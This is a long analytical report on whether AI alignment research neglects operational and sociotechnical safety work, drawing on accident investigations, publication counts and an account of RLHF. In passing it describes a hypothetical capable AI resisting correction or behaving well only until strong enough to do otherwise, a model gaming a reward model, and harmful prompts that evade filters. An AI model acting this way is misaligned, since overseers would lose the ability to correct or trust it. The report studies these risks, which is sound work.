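# Has alignment research undervalued operational and sociotechnical safety work?

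## Solution-seeking research and the work said to be undervalued

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, or in line with stated values. It grew out of a worry about machines much more capable than people, and some of its researchers still hope to resolve that worry completely. In this report, "solution-seeking research" means their search for a method that, once found, would make highly capable AI safe.

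Operational safety work is less glamorous than solution-seeking research. It involves testing each new model, deciding whether to launch it, monitoring it in use, fixing it, responding to incidents and sometimes withdrawing it, and it continues for as long as anyone runs the system. It overlaps with sociotechnical work, which looks at a technology together with the people, organisations, incentives and rules around it. Since about 2020, critics have accused alignment researchers of treating both kinds of work as secondary, or as product work that mostly speeds up AI development.

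The work said to be undervalued falls into four kinds, and accidents unrelated to chatbots illustrate them well. The workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) collects several such accidents and cites nothing later than 2020.

- Deployment practice means deciding how, when and with what checks to put a system into use. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because the software could not tell the truck's white side from the sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put much of the blame elsewhere. The car judged drivers' attention by how they handled the steering wheel, and that was a poor way to keep them engaged.
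- Harm to users covers what a product does to the people it serves, even when it works as designed. Netflix ran a public contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of their viewing records.
- Institutional design concerns who is responsible for what, and who checks. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had the means to review operators' behaviour after the fact but, the NTSB found, "rarely did so".
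- Maintenance keeps a system right as the world changes. A Houston cancer hospital put $62 million over five years into an adviser built on IBM's Watson. In 2018 a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer on evidence that included only four lung-cancer patients, and four cases were too few to shift Watson's output. (Raji and Dobbe link the project's end to this episode, but the hospital had broken with IBM by 2017, so it can only illustrate the weakness.)

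Part of the disagreement is over what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, found researchers using it for a system that reliably does the task its users set, for a system whose effects on society are acceptable, and for a system that does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. The phrase first appeared around 2016 among people worried about AI takeover, and academics and companies later adopted it. The three aims can conflict. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher who fears takeover can object that it also makes the model more competent, and therefore more dangerous without specific countermeasures.

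### The case for ranking it low

The case for giving operational work low priority is better than its critics usually allow. A good primary source is *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a July 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for about 25 years. Soares considered about a dozen research plans and asked whether each addressed the hard part of the problem. Most of the essay is imagined dialogue, and Soares warns that the real people might not recognise themselves in it.

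The reasoning starts from how developers correct present models, which is by training them on people's judgements of their answers. This works as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a system proposes plans too intricate for anyone to follow, the judges' approval is no longer much evidence that the plans are good.

Soares adds a stronger claim, the "sharp left turn", that at some point a system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond anything it met in training, while its good behaviour will not. Soares compares this to evolution, which shaped humans to leave descendants, only for humans to invent birth control once they were clever enough. More training might not fix the problem, because an AI might pick up abilities by routes that training does not control, just as modern people get much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Soares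 thinks nobody has any idea how to keep a highly capable system aimed even at the single goal of making as much diamond as possible, which is far simpler than "tell the truth". Soares's preceding essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, likewise describes the hard bits as "much more technical than moral", because working out how to aim such a system at all is harder than choosing where to aim it.

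If that is right, fixes for current products may not carry over. The essay includes a real exchange on this point. Stuart Armstrong had proposed offering alignment as a service for limited AI systems and upgrading it step by step. The service would begin with image classifiers that ask for guidance when a picture is ambiguous. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that making a classifier cautious and making an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) safe are different problems, like building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. He thought that moving resources from AGI to classifiers "seems wasteful" and might also persuade the field that it was making progress when it was not.

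In most engineering, when a fix fails to carry over, engineers can see the failure and try again. The next premise is that this may not be possible with a highly capable system. If it had the wrong goals, it might resist correction or do its damage before anyone could react, so the first serious failure could be the last. Soares does not expect much warning either, writing that his model does not predict a lot more advance evidence than researchers already had. Armstrong, on the other side of the argument, agreed that there might be no time to retrofit alignment to the first AGI.

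A company whose chatbot gets things wrong or insults its customers will lose them, so it will pay engineers to fix the fault whether or not any alignment researcher takes an interest. Armstrong's plan relied on this incentive, since companies already value software that does not misbehave in new situations. No customer is paying for the safety of a system that does not exist yet, and few people are willing to work on that problem unpaid. Soares put the number pursuing foundational questions of the kind MIRI supported at three to six, and forecast "death by problem not assailed" for the field as it stood. He thought that fifty might have a real chance of unravelling something. So the next researcher should work on the problems others neglect, even at poor odds.

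Soares responds separately to institutional work, telling an imagined advocate of agreements between AI companies that the chance had passed by late 2015. Even a successful alliance, Soares argues, would need leaders who could tell a good safety plan from a bad one. Soares raises the same objection to government regulation and adds that building a dangerous system gets cheaper every year. But Soares also calls good enough global coordination a "win condition" and encourages people to attempt it. The whole argument ranks approaches, and Soares praises many of those ranked low. For example, Soares considers training a system to ask for clarification a fine tool that it would be embarrassing not to try.

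The solution-seeking outlook is still current. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a 2026 MIRI statement that calls for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The wording fits the older view that the problem can be solved once and for all. But the demand is strongly institutional, so MIRI has moved a long way from the 2022 ranking, at least on politics.

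### How well the premises hold up

The essay's argument depends mostly on the sharp left turn, in which abilities outrun good behaviour in a single jump. If that happens, a patch to a 2022 image classifier is worth very little. But the essay does not explain which new route to ability would defeat which safeguard, so the claim is hard to test or refute.

Even if image classifiers do not resemble AGI, some safety work on current systems could still carry over. A patch to a model may well fail to carry over, but a habit of reading the logs, or a rule about who can stop a launch, belongs to the organisation, which will still be there when its models are far more capable. Whether such practices would help against a system cleverer than its overseers is a fair but separate question.

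The premise that a first failure may be final arguably also supports operational and sociotechnical work, because with only one attempt, missing a warning is as harmful as a flaw in the theory. Uber had its oversight tool but hardly used it. Even a perfect alignment method would need people to install it correctly, leave it on and check its output.

The commercial premise looks weakest. Raji and Dobbe point out that US law protects video records unusually well, which gave Netflix's subscribers grounds to sue, and they doubt the company would have backed down without that protection. Where legal protection was weaker, as with screen addiction among young people, they saw no meaningful effect on corporate decisions. So companies have a commercial reason to fix the faults that cost them money, but not every harmful fault does. Even a commercial reason may not be enough, since Uber had strong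 reasons to avoid killing a pedestrian and one of its self-driving cars still killed one.

It was fair to describe researchers as scarce in 2022, but it is less so now. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. The premise also assumes that the same people could do either job. Some could, but a person who is good at running incident response probably wouldn't otherwise have worked on the mathematics of goal-directed minds, or vice versa.

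### How the charge of neglect took shape

Critics usually start with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which turned a philosophical worry into a technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the 2016 paper's five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from training. *Concrete Problems* defines an accident as a case in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results.

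Raji and Dobbe tested that vocabulary against real accidents, including the four above, and some of it fitted. Uber's distracted operator looks like a case of "absent supervision", a standard problem in the technical literature, and Tesla's driver could interrupt the system, as research on "safe interruptibility" intends. In both cases the technical feature existed, but people still died. Investigators blamed Uber's safety culture and, in the Tesla case, the driver's misplaced trust, which the car's design had done too little to prevent. Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety research often neglects the ordinary engineering stages, including integration and maintenance, where problems are "most pronounced and best addressed". Their cases show that a taxonomy built around the designer's intent can describe an accident correctly but miss its cause, though a handful of hand-picked cases cannot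 show how common this is.

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, came at the matter from teaching. They wanted to know what graduate students in AI should learn about society, and they borrowed a list of "abstraction traps" that Selbst and colleagues had drawn up in 2019:

- The framing trap is leaving part of the real system out of the model of it.
- The portability trap is carrying a solution into a setting it does not fit.
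- The formalism trap is mistaking a mathematical definition for the human matter it stands for.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a technology changes the society it enters.
- The solutionism trap is believing that technology alone can solve a social or political problem.

They advise going through the list backwards, so that researchers first ask whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. In their view, sociotechnical inquiry in AI safety "remains limited to catastrophic risk evaluation". They make similar criticisms of research on fairness in machine learning and on human-robot interaction, and they credit AI safety with questioning how objectives are chosen. These judgments are interpretations of the three fields' histories and are not based on measurements.

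In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community as a group with shared moral commitments and its own ways of producing knowledge, sustained through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They also thought the group's proposals had converged on "a narrow set of technical solutions", a line that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes with approval. Their account offered a reason why researchers might continue to miss what Raji and Dobbe had said they were missing.

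*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a November 2023 workshop at Stanford that brought the two camps together. One exchange concerned a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose a person cares about several independent things, and a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, if the machine optimises for long enough, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad by the person's own standards, because the machine sacrifices what the proxy omits to increase what it includes. This is a classic argument for worrying about alignment. Hadfield-Menell then applied the same mathematics to the concerns of several people instead of one. Anyone whose concerns the system omits ends up worse off, rather than just missing a share of the benefit. Alignment theory therefore provides an argument for including more people.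 Members of the audience noted that this argument may fail if the things people care about are not independent, as is often the case in real life.

Dobbe restated the charge in 2025 in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. Großmann's version, from November 2026, is the most sweeping. Großmann argues that human values give no single fixed target, that no general procedure can guarantee a system will hit a target across open-ended use, and that well-aligned systems can still be harmful collectively. Großmann concludes that safety is "an ongoing challenge". Großmann supports the second claim with results in computational complexity, one of which shows that checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks (no known method does it efficiently in all cases) and undecidable for architectures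 that can run any program (no method can do it in all cases).

Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, and they leave room for guarantees about restricted systems. They also support the critics less than they seem to, because Großmann applies the same kind of result to monitoring. No algorithm can decide at run time, in every case, whether an action will cause harm, and some harmful prompts can be built so that no efficient filter will recognise them. If worst-case impossibility counted against looking for a solution, it would also count against operational safeguards. The results do support the weaker claim that both kinds of work will leave gaps that somebody will have to keep dealing with.

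### Three claims inside one charge

People who say that the field undervalues operational and sociotechnical work may mean any of three things:

- researchers do little of it;
- it has low status among them;
- more of it would reduce risk more than further technical research would.

None of these implies the others. For example, hospitals do a great deal of cleaning and cleaners get little recognition for it, but whether another cleaner would save more lives than another surgeon depends on the hospital.

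Measuring how much of this work gets done means counting papers, staff, budgets or hours, and every count needs a definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest one, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Operational work would qualify under that definition, but they argue that researchers and organisations in the field do not consistently use the term that way. Definitions are also unclear within the literature. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, started from 37,260 abstracts in language processing and ended with 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment. When their annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align a system to, the most frequent label was "underspecified". Papers are also a poor record of operations, because engineers do not usually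 publish work such as rolling back a faulty model. A small share of publications is therefore weak evidence about what companies do internally.

Status shows in who gets hired, funded and listened to, and in who can delay a launch. Ahmed's study and Transformer's reporting both bear on this. To join the AI Alignment Forum, the community's closest equivalent to a journal, people have to win the trust of existing members, even if they do alignment work professionally. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. So a fairly small group decides which work has status, but this doesn't show how highly it ranks operational work. The same network of people and money produced METR, a nonprofit whose purpose is to test frontier models, and testing is clearly operational work.

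Companies' own safety frameworks also offer evidence of their priorities, since they set out what obliges a company to act. Silva and Oduro (2026) report in *Whose Safety?* that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discrimination, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. This is decent evidence that some harms to users rank low, but not that operations do, because setting thresholds and required responses is itself operational work.

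Soares's essay mainly complains that most of the field, weighted by hours worked, was not attacking the central technical problem. People were studying local quirks of current systems and calling that alignment. The critics think the field is absorbed in a grand technical solution, while Soares, the best-known advocate of seeking one, thinks hardly anybody is trying. They could both be right if most researchers were doing something in between, such as technical studies of present models that neither help an operator nor address the central problem. The essay also remarks that newcomers at worst do capabilities work (work whose main effect is to make AI more able or more useful) under "a thin veneer of alignment research". That remark does not prove low status by itself, since it is not Soares's main complaint and Soares is not a typical alignment researcher.

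For anyone deciding where to put money or a career, the most important question is whether more operational work would reduce risk more than further technical research. Head counts and prestige cannot answer it, because a field may do little of something that is not worth much. The useful evidence is about what caused actual failures, what would have prevented them, and whether anyone has tried those measures and seen fewer failures. Expert opinion helps a little by showing where people in the field disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), conducted from March 2023 to February 2024, asked people in the field which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk and whether it could backfire.

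Accident investigations provide stronger evidence about the kinds of failure they cover. The NTSB could trace two deaths to particular failures of supervision and attention. But investigators can only examine what has already happened, and people who expect a sharp left turn will reply that a crash in Tempe is no guide to an unprecedented failure. That reply would be somewhat weaker if failures in the most capable systems so far turned out to have familiar causes, such as a check that nobody carried out.

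## Counts of published safety research, 2020 to 2025

Counting publications can partly answer whether researchers do little operational or sociotechnical work. The AI Disclosures Project, a programme of the Social Science Research Council, produced a detailed count of company research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They concluded that the companies "severely neglect" the behavioural and business risks of AI in use.

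### How the count works

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "GPT". They added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of 9,439 items on generative AI.

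A keyword filter first kept any paper that used at least one word from a long list, ranging from "safety" and "bias" to "testing" and "evaluation". An OpenAI language model then removed most of these, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model also sorted each remaining paper into exactly one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment before deployment, interpretability (working out how a model works internally) and transparency, ethics and bias, privacy and security, AI agents, policy and governance, and risks after deployment.

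Each paper could have only one category, so several well-cited papers on persuasion and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing users ahead of truth or their interests, ended up under alignment, although these are plainly risks to users. Strauss and colleagues therefore also ran keyword searches for high-stakes subjects across all the generative AI papers.

Most results split the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This shrinks the sample by about two-fifths, because many authors work outside the eleven institutions.

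The table lists 383 safety papers from companies and 795 from universities. The row labelled as all generative AI research lists 2,157 and 6,104, but it must exclude the safety papers, because the four numbers add up to the overall total of 9,439. Companies therefore published 2,540 papers, 15.1% of them on safety, and universities published 6,899, 11.5% of them on safety. Splitting the credit among authors changes these shares only slightly, to about 17% and 12%. By this measure, companies devote a larger share of their published research to safety than universities do, so the complaint has to be about which kind of safety they study.

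### Where company research went

Companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both categories grew quickly. Companies gave policy and post-deployment risks low priority throughout. Their research on bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues judge that eventually only academics were giving it attention. In the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), they write that commercial imperatives and concerns about existential risk took precedence.

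The growth of testing complicates the charge, since testing a model before launch is operational work. But publishing a paper that introduces a benchmark is very different from a company running the benchmark and delaying a launch over the result. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with AI in real use, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35% and were similar for companies and universities.

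Company papers are also cited far more, averaging 78 citations each after credit is split, against 22 for university papers. Google DeepMind alone has 69,453 citations, nearly as many as the 78,858 for all six universities together. If companies stop publishing on bias, a student looking for a well-cited line of work has less reason to start on it.

A single missing paper can change these citation totals substantially, though. The data omit OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by roughly three-quarters.

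### The 4% figure

The most quoted result comes from the keyword searches, which matched 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%), again with credit split among authors. The table below shows the counts for each subject as rates.

| Subject | Some of the words searched for | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 15 | 6 |
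| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing, spam | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on users | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | marketing, recruiting | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure | audits, model cards | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 1 | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for more than the whole gap between companies and universities. Companies published on accuracy at twice the academic rate, which fits the argument that firms will fix faults their customers notice. Both groups published very little on influence over users, and at nearly the same rate. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, which had already led to lawsuits by then.

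The 4% figure is uncertain because the searches behind it miss relevant papers and catch some irrelevant ones, and nobody knows which error is bigger. The word lists are narrow. A paper about diagnosing patients would not count as medical unless its title or abstract mentioned a hospital, a clinician or health insurance, and none of the lists includes self-harm or mental health. But the list for influence on users includes "reward-hacking", which is mostly a fault in how a model learns.

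The denominator matters even more, because the 4% is a share of all generative AI research, including work on faster training or better image generation that would not be expected to discuss hospitals. Strauss and colleagues also give the proportion of matches on each subject that were safety papers. Those proportions imply about 114 safety papers on these subjects out of 693, or roughly one in six, for companies and universities combined. That is still a modest share for medicine, finance, misinformation and five other subjects together, but it is much larger than 4%.

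The project's searches measured how many titles and abstracts contained certain words. Its blog post, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), overstates the result by presenting the figure as the share of generative AI papers that "address real-world deployment impacts".

Only four papers in the database deal with moderation and filtering. Judging by their titles, two are about Google's advertisements, one is about open-source software projects, and one is about explaining social bias to people who moderate toxic content. None seems to be about the filters around a chatbot. Companies do run such filters, so the lack of papers cannot mean that nobody is working on them.

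### Why few papers need not mean little work

The sample excludes system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model's tests and safeguards when it launches. Leaving them out of a count of research is reasonable because they are partly marketing and vary in length and rigour, but they are also where a company is most likely to report the testing that critics want to see. Meta is also undersampled, because nobody collected papers from its website. It has 64 papers after credit-splitting, compared with 969 for Google DeepMind.

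A lot of operational work would never become a paper. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of who is working on what, lists, for example, a mitigations team at Google DeepMind whose work includes banning accounts.

Companies also have reasons to keep publishable work to themselves. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, mention several:

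- A safety technique may also make a model more capable, so publishing it helps competitors.
- Some results could be useful to foreign governments, or to people trying to get round the safeguards.
- Writing a paper is a chore.

Strauss and colleagues also point to legal risk as a reason not to publish. A company's logs may contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulative behaviour, and a company facing lawsuits has little reason to publish it. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. A fall in papers on bias could therefore reflect less research, less publishing or both.

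None of these reasons depends on believing that alignment has a decisive solution, or that deployment is beneath a serious researcher. Strauss and colleagues do blame belief in part, arguing that "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with unlikely but catastrophic futures, led companies to look for danger inside the model rather than in how people use it. This history is plausible, but the keyword results pool all five companies, so they cannot show whether firms founded on such worries differ from Microsoft or Meta. Universities, which have no chatbot business to protect, reach only 6% on the same searches.

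Delaney and colleagues provide a better test of the ideological explanation, although they did not design their study for that purpose. They sorted 80 safety papers by topic, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one involved a "model organism", a model made to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault and test remedies. Two were about making systems safe by design, and none were about controlling an AI that its developers do not trust.

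Those last subjects should have had more papers if fear of catastrophe were driving the choice of research. Human feedback, the dominant subject, makes chatbots more useful and less likely to offend. The pattern looks more like the result of commercial incentives than of ideology. Interpretability is a partial exception because its commercial value is less obvious, though it is fairly harmless to publish.

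*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* doesn't measure how much companies work on deployed systems, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately excluded research on correcting those systems. Small counts like theirs can also change a lot when an error is fixed. Their total rose from 61 papers to 80 after they found an error in their code that had wrongly excluded some papers. The summary on the website of the publisher, IAPS, still gives the original total.

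Unpublished work can also distort the counts in the other direction, making safety look like a bigger part of companies' research than it is. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One commenter pointed out that Finke had missed a separate blog where Anthropic puts much of its safety work. Another objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If so, the 15.1% calculated above probably overstates the share of effort that companies put into safety.

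Still, secrecy does harm even where the work is excellent, because other companies cannot copy a safeguard they have never heard of, and outsiders cannot tell a good monitoring team from an understaffed one. The count by Strauss and colleagues is decent evidence that the public knows little about AI in use, but much weaker evidence that companies do little safety work on it.

### What conference papers are about

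Conference papers are a fairer test of what academic researchers choose to study. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, so the decline in bias research at the companies was not part of a general decline in ethics research.

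They also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used, based on its title and abstract. Of 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, 1.1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a deployed system. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

This is the best quantitative support for the critics, because a researcher who wanted to study AI in use would normally say so in the abstract. However, the result depends partly on how safety was defined. Silva and Oduro followed companies' own frameworks and counted research on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control as safety. They classed most work on bias in language models as ethics and put work on the reliability of narrower or deployed systems in a separate category. These definitions made it unlikely that a safety paper would be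 about a hospital's software.

Soares could also complain about the same data. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk account for 28 of the safety papers, and the theory of goal-directed agents for another 37. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72%. So most safety research at these conferences does fall between the two camps.

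Under broader definitions of safety, the field looks more varied. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 and argued that the field had never been only about existential risk. The most common subject was noise and outliers in data, followed by a lack of monitoring. However, the most cited examples under "monitoring" are methods for interpreting neural networks, not the operational work of watching a product in use. The search terms "safe", "robust" and "align" also bring in much ordinary engineering, while the reviewers excluded papers tied to one application, where much practical safety work belongs.

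Broader definitions of safety research produce much larger counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023.

The distance between safety and ethics researchers matters here because most conference work on harm to people is done in ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Yet about half of the researchers with two or more papers had worked in both fields, according to a keyword test that is easy to pass. The separation is real but probably less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests.

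Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 safety and ethics papers for how far they engaged with the other field. The model placed 95.4% under "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. The scores can't show a refusal, because a paper on the inner workings of a small network may leave out ethics only because it isn't relevant to the topic. Their comparison of the two fields' subjects is more useful. They found that safety research mostly aims to anticipate risks from future capabilities, ethics research addresses injustice and tangible harm, and both include concerns about transparency and weak governance.

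### Counts that reach 2026

Safety research has kept growing since these samples closed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers made up 6.1% of the total in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, excluding that year's NeurIPS. Across all years, 199 of the 2,328 safety papers were about safeguards and 53 about monitoring, 11% in total. Another 657 were about interpretability and 26 about policy. Operational subjects are therefore a noticeable minority, although the safeguards proposed in these papers may never have been used in a product.

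By the post's count, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers available in full did. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change the trend. Most conference papers on safety now come from people with no visible connection to the close-knit alignment community, so any prejudice that community has against operational work can explain only part of what gets published.

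Staffing trends differ from publication trends. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and non-technical work at 500, up from 100. The non-technical share of the field rose from a quarter to nearly half in three years. These are one person's estimates, and non-technical work is not the same as operational work, since a policy analyst and an on-call engineer do very different jobs. Still, the estimates make it hard to argue that the field as a whole has room only for technical research.

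### Access to deployment data

Some researchers who would like to study AI in use can't. Ethics researchers are clearly interested in real harm, but only 4.8% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample drew on deployed systems and 4.9% on audits. One likely reason is that AI companies hold the data.

According to Strauss and colleagues, a company can see how its model answers different kinds of people, which failures its staff have recorded, what data they used to adjust the model and how it scores on internal tests. Outsiders have only databases of incidents that reached the press, collections of chats that are old or heavily aggregated, and their own tests of public models. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not businesses that build products on the model.

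That omission matters because a model inside another firm's product may lack the filters and instructions that the developer adds in its own app. The firm building the product is then responsible for adding its own. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many firms do so, or how well.

They propose a system of graded access, modelled partly on the reporting of financial trades. For high-risk uses, companies would supply logs of events, traces of how the system handled each request, and records of which model version was running. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand anything. Legal protection would encourage companies to take part, since the data they share could otherwise be used as evidence in lawsuits against them.

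This looks technically feasible, because companies already collect most of the data for their own engineers, but it may not reveal the harms that matter most. The event logs would use differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. That works well for common patterns, such as a model flattering its users slightly too often, but a severe harm to a handful of people could disappear into the noise or fall outside an academic's limited sample. An auditor with fuller access might find it, but a non-disclosure agreement could prevent the auditor from publishing it.

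## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the charge of being capabilities work

Human feedback was the most common subject among the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted, but some people who worry about AI think much of that work should not count as safety research. They object to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed RLHF, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Critics concluded that it was capabilities work and had brought dangerous AI closer. If they are right, the objection applies to much more than RLHF, because most work that makes a deployed system behave better also makes it easier to sell.

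### How RLHF works

The best-known account of the method is by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to make InstructGPT out of an earlier model, GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When the researchers told it, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more suggestions for stories. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in four steps:

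1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned from those comparisons to give any answer a score that predicts how much people will like it.
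4. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts with no people involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

If the reward model gives two answers scores of *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%.

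The fourth step needs a safeguard because the reward model only approximates the contractors' taste. A model trained against it for long enough will find bad answers that score well. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, has described a model rewarded for positive sentiment that ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from each score, equal to β × log(p_new/p_old), where p_new is the probability that the current model gives that answer, p_old is the probability after step 1, and β sets the penalty's strength. An answer that the earlier model would almost never have given needs a very high score to outweigh the penalty.

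### What InstructGPT gained

The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. On tasks where answers should have used only the text the user supplied, GPT-3's answers contained made-up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT's 21%. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

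Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was at the time a better investment than training larger ones. They saw this as good news for alignment, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety technique that costs little. But anyone who thinks that better products hasten dangerous AI could cite the same conclusion as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback is capabilities work.

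The gains in safety were narrower. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but without that instruction it was no less toxic, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3 on the paper's two bias tests. In most cases it did what the user asked even if the result could be harmful. That was partly by design, since the contractors prioritized helpfulness during training and put truth and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

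The paper also openly reports that the contractors whose judgement went into the model were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want. They raised this sociotechnical question in 2022 and left it for later work.

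### Why safety researchers wanted it

When Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, he thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions by their likely consequences, and to train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well until it was strong enough to do otherwise, then cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. Soares's objection to present methods, described earlier, starts from much the same weaknesses, but he and Christiano disagree about whether it is worth building the flawed version first.

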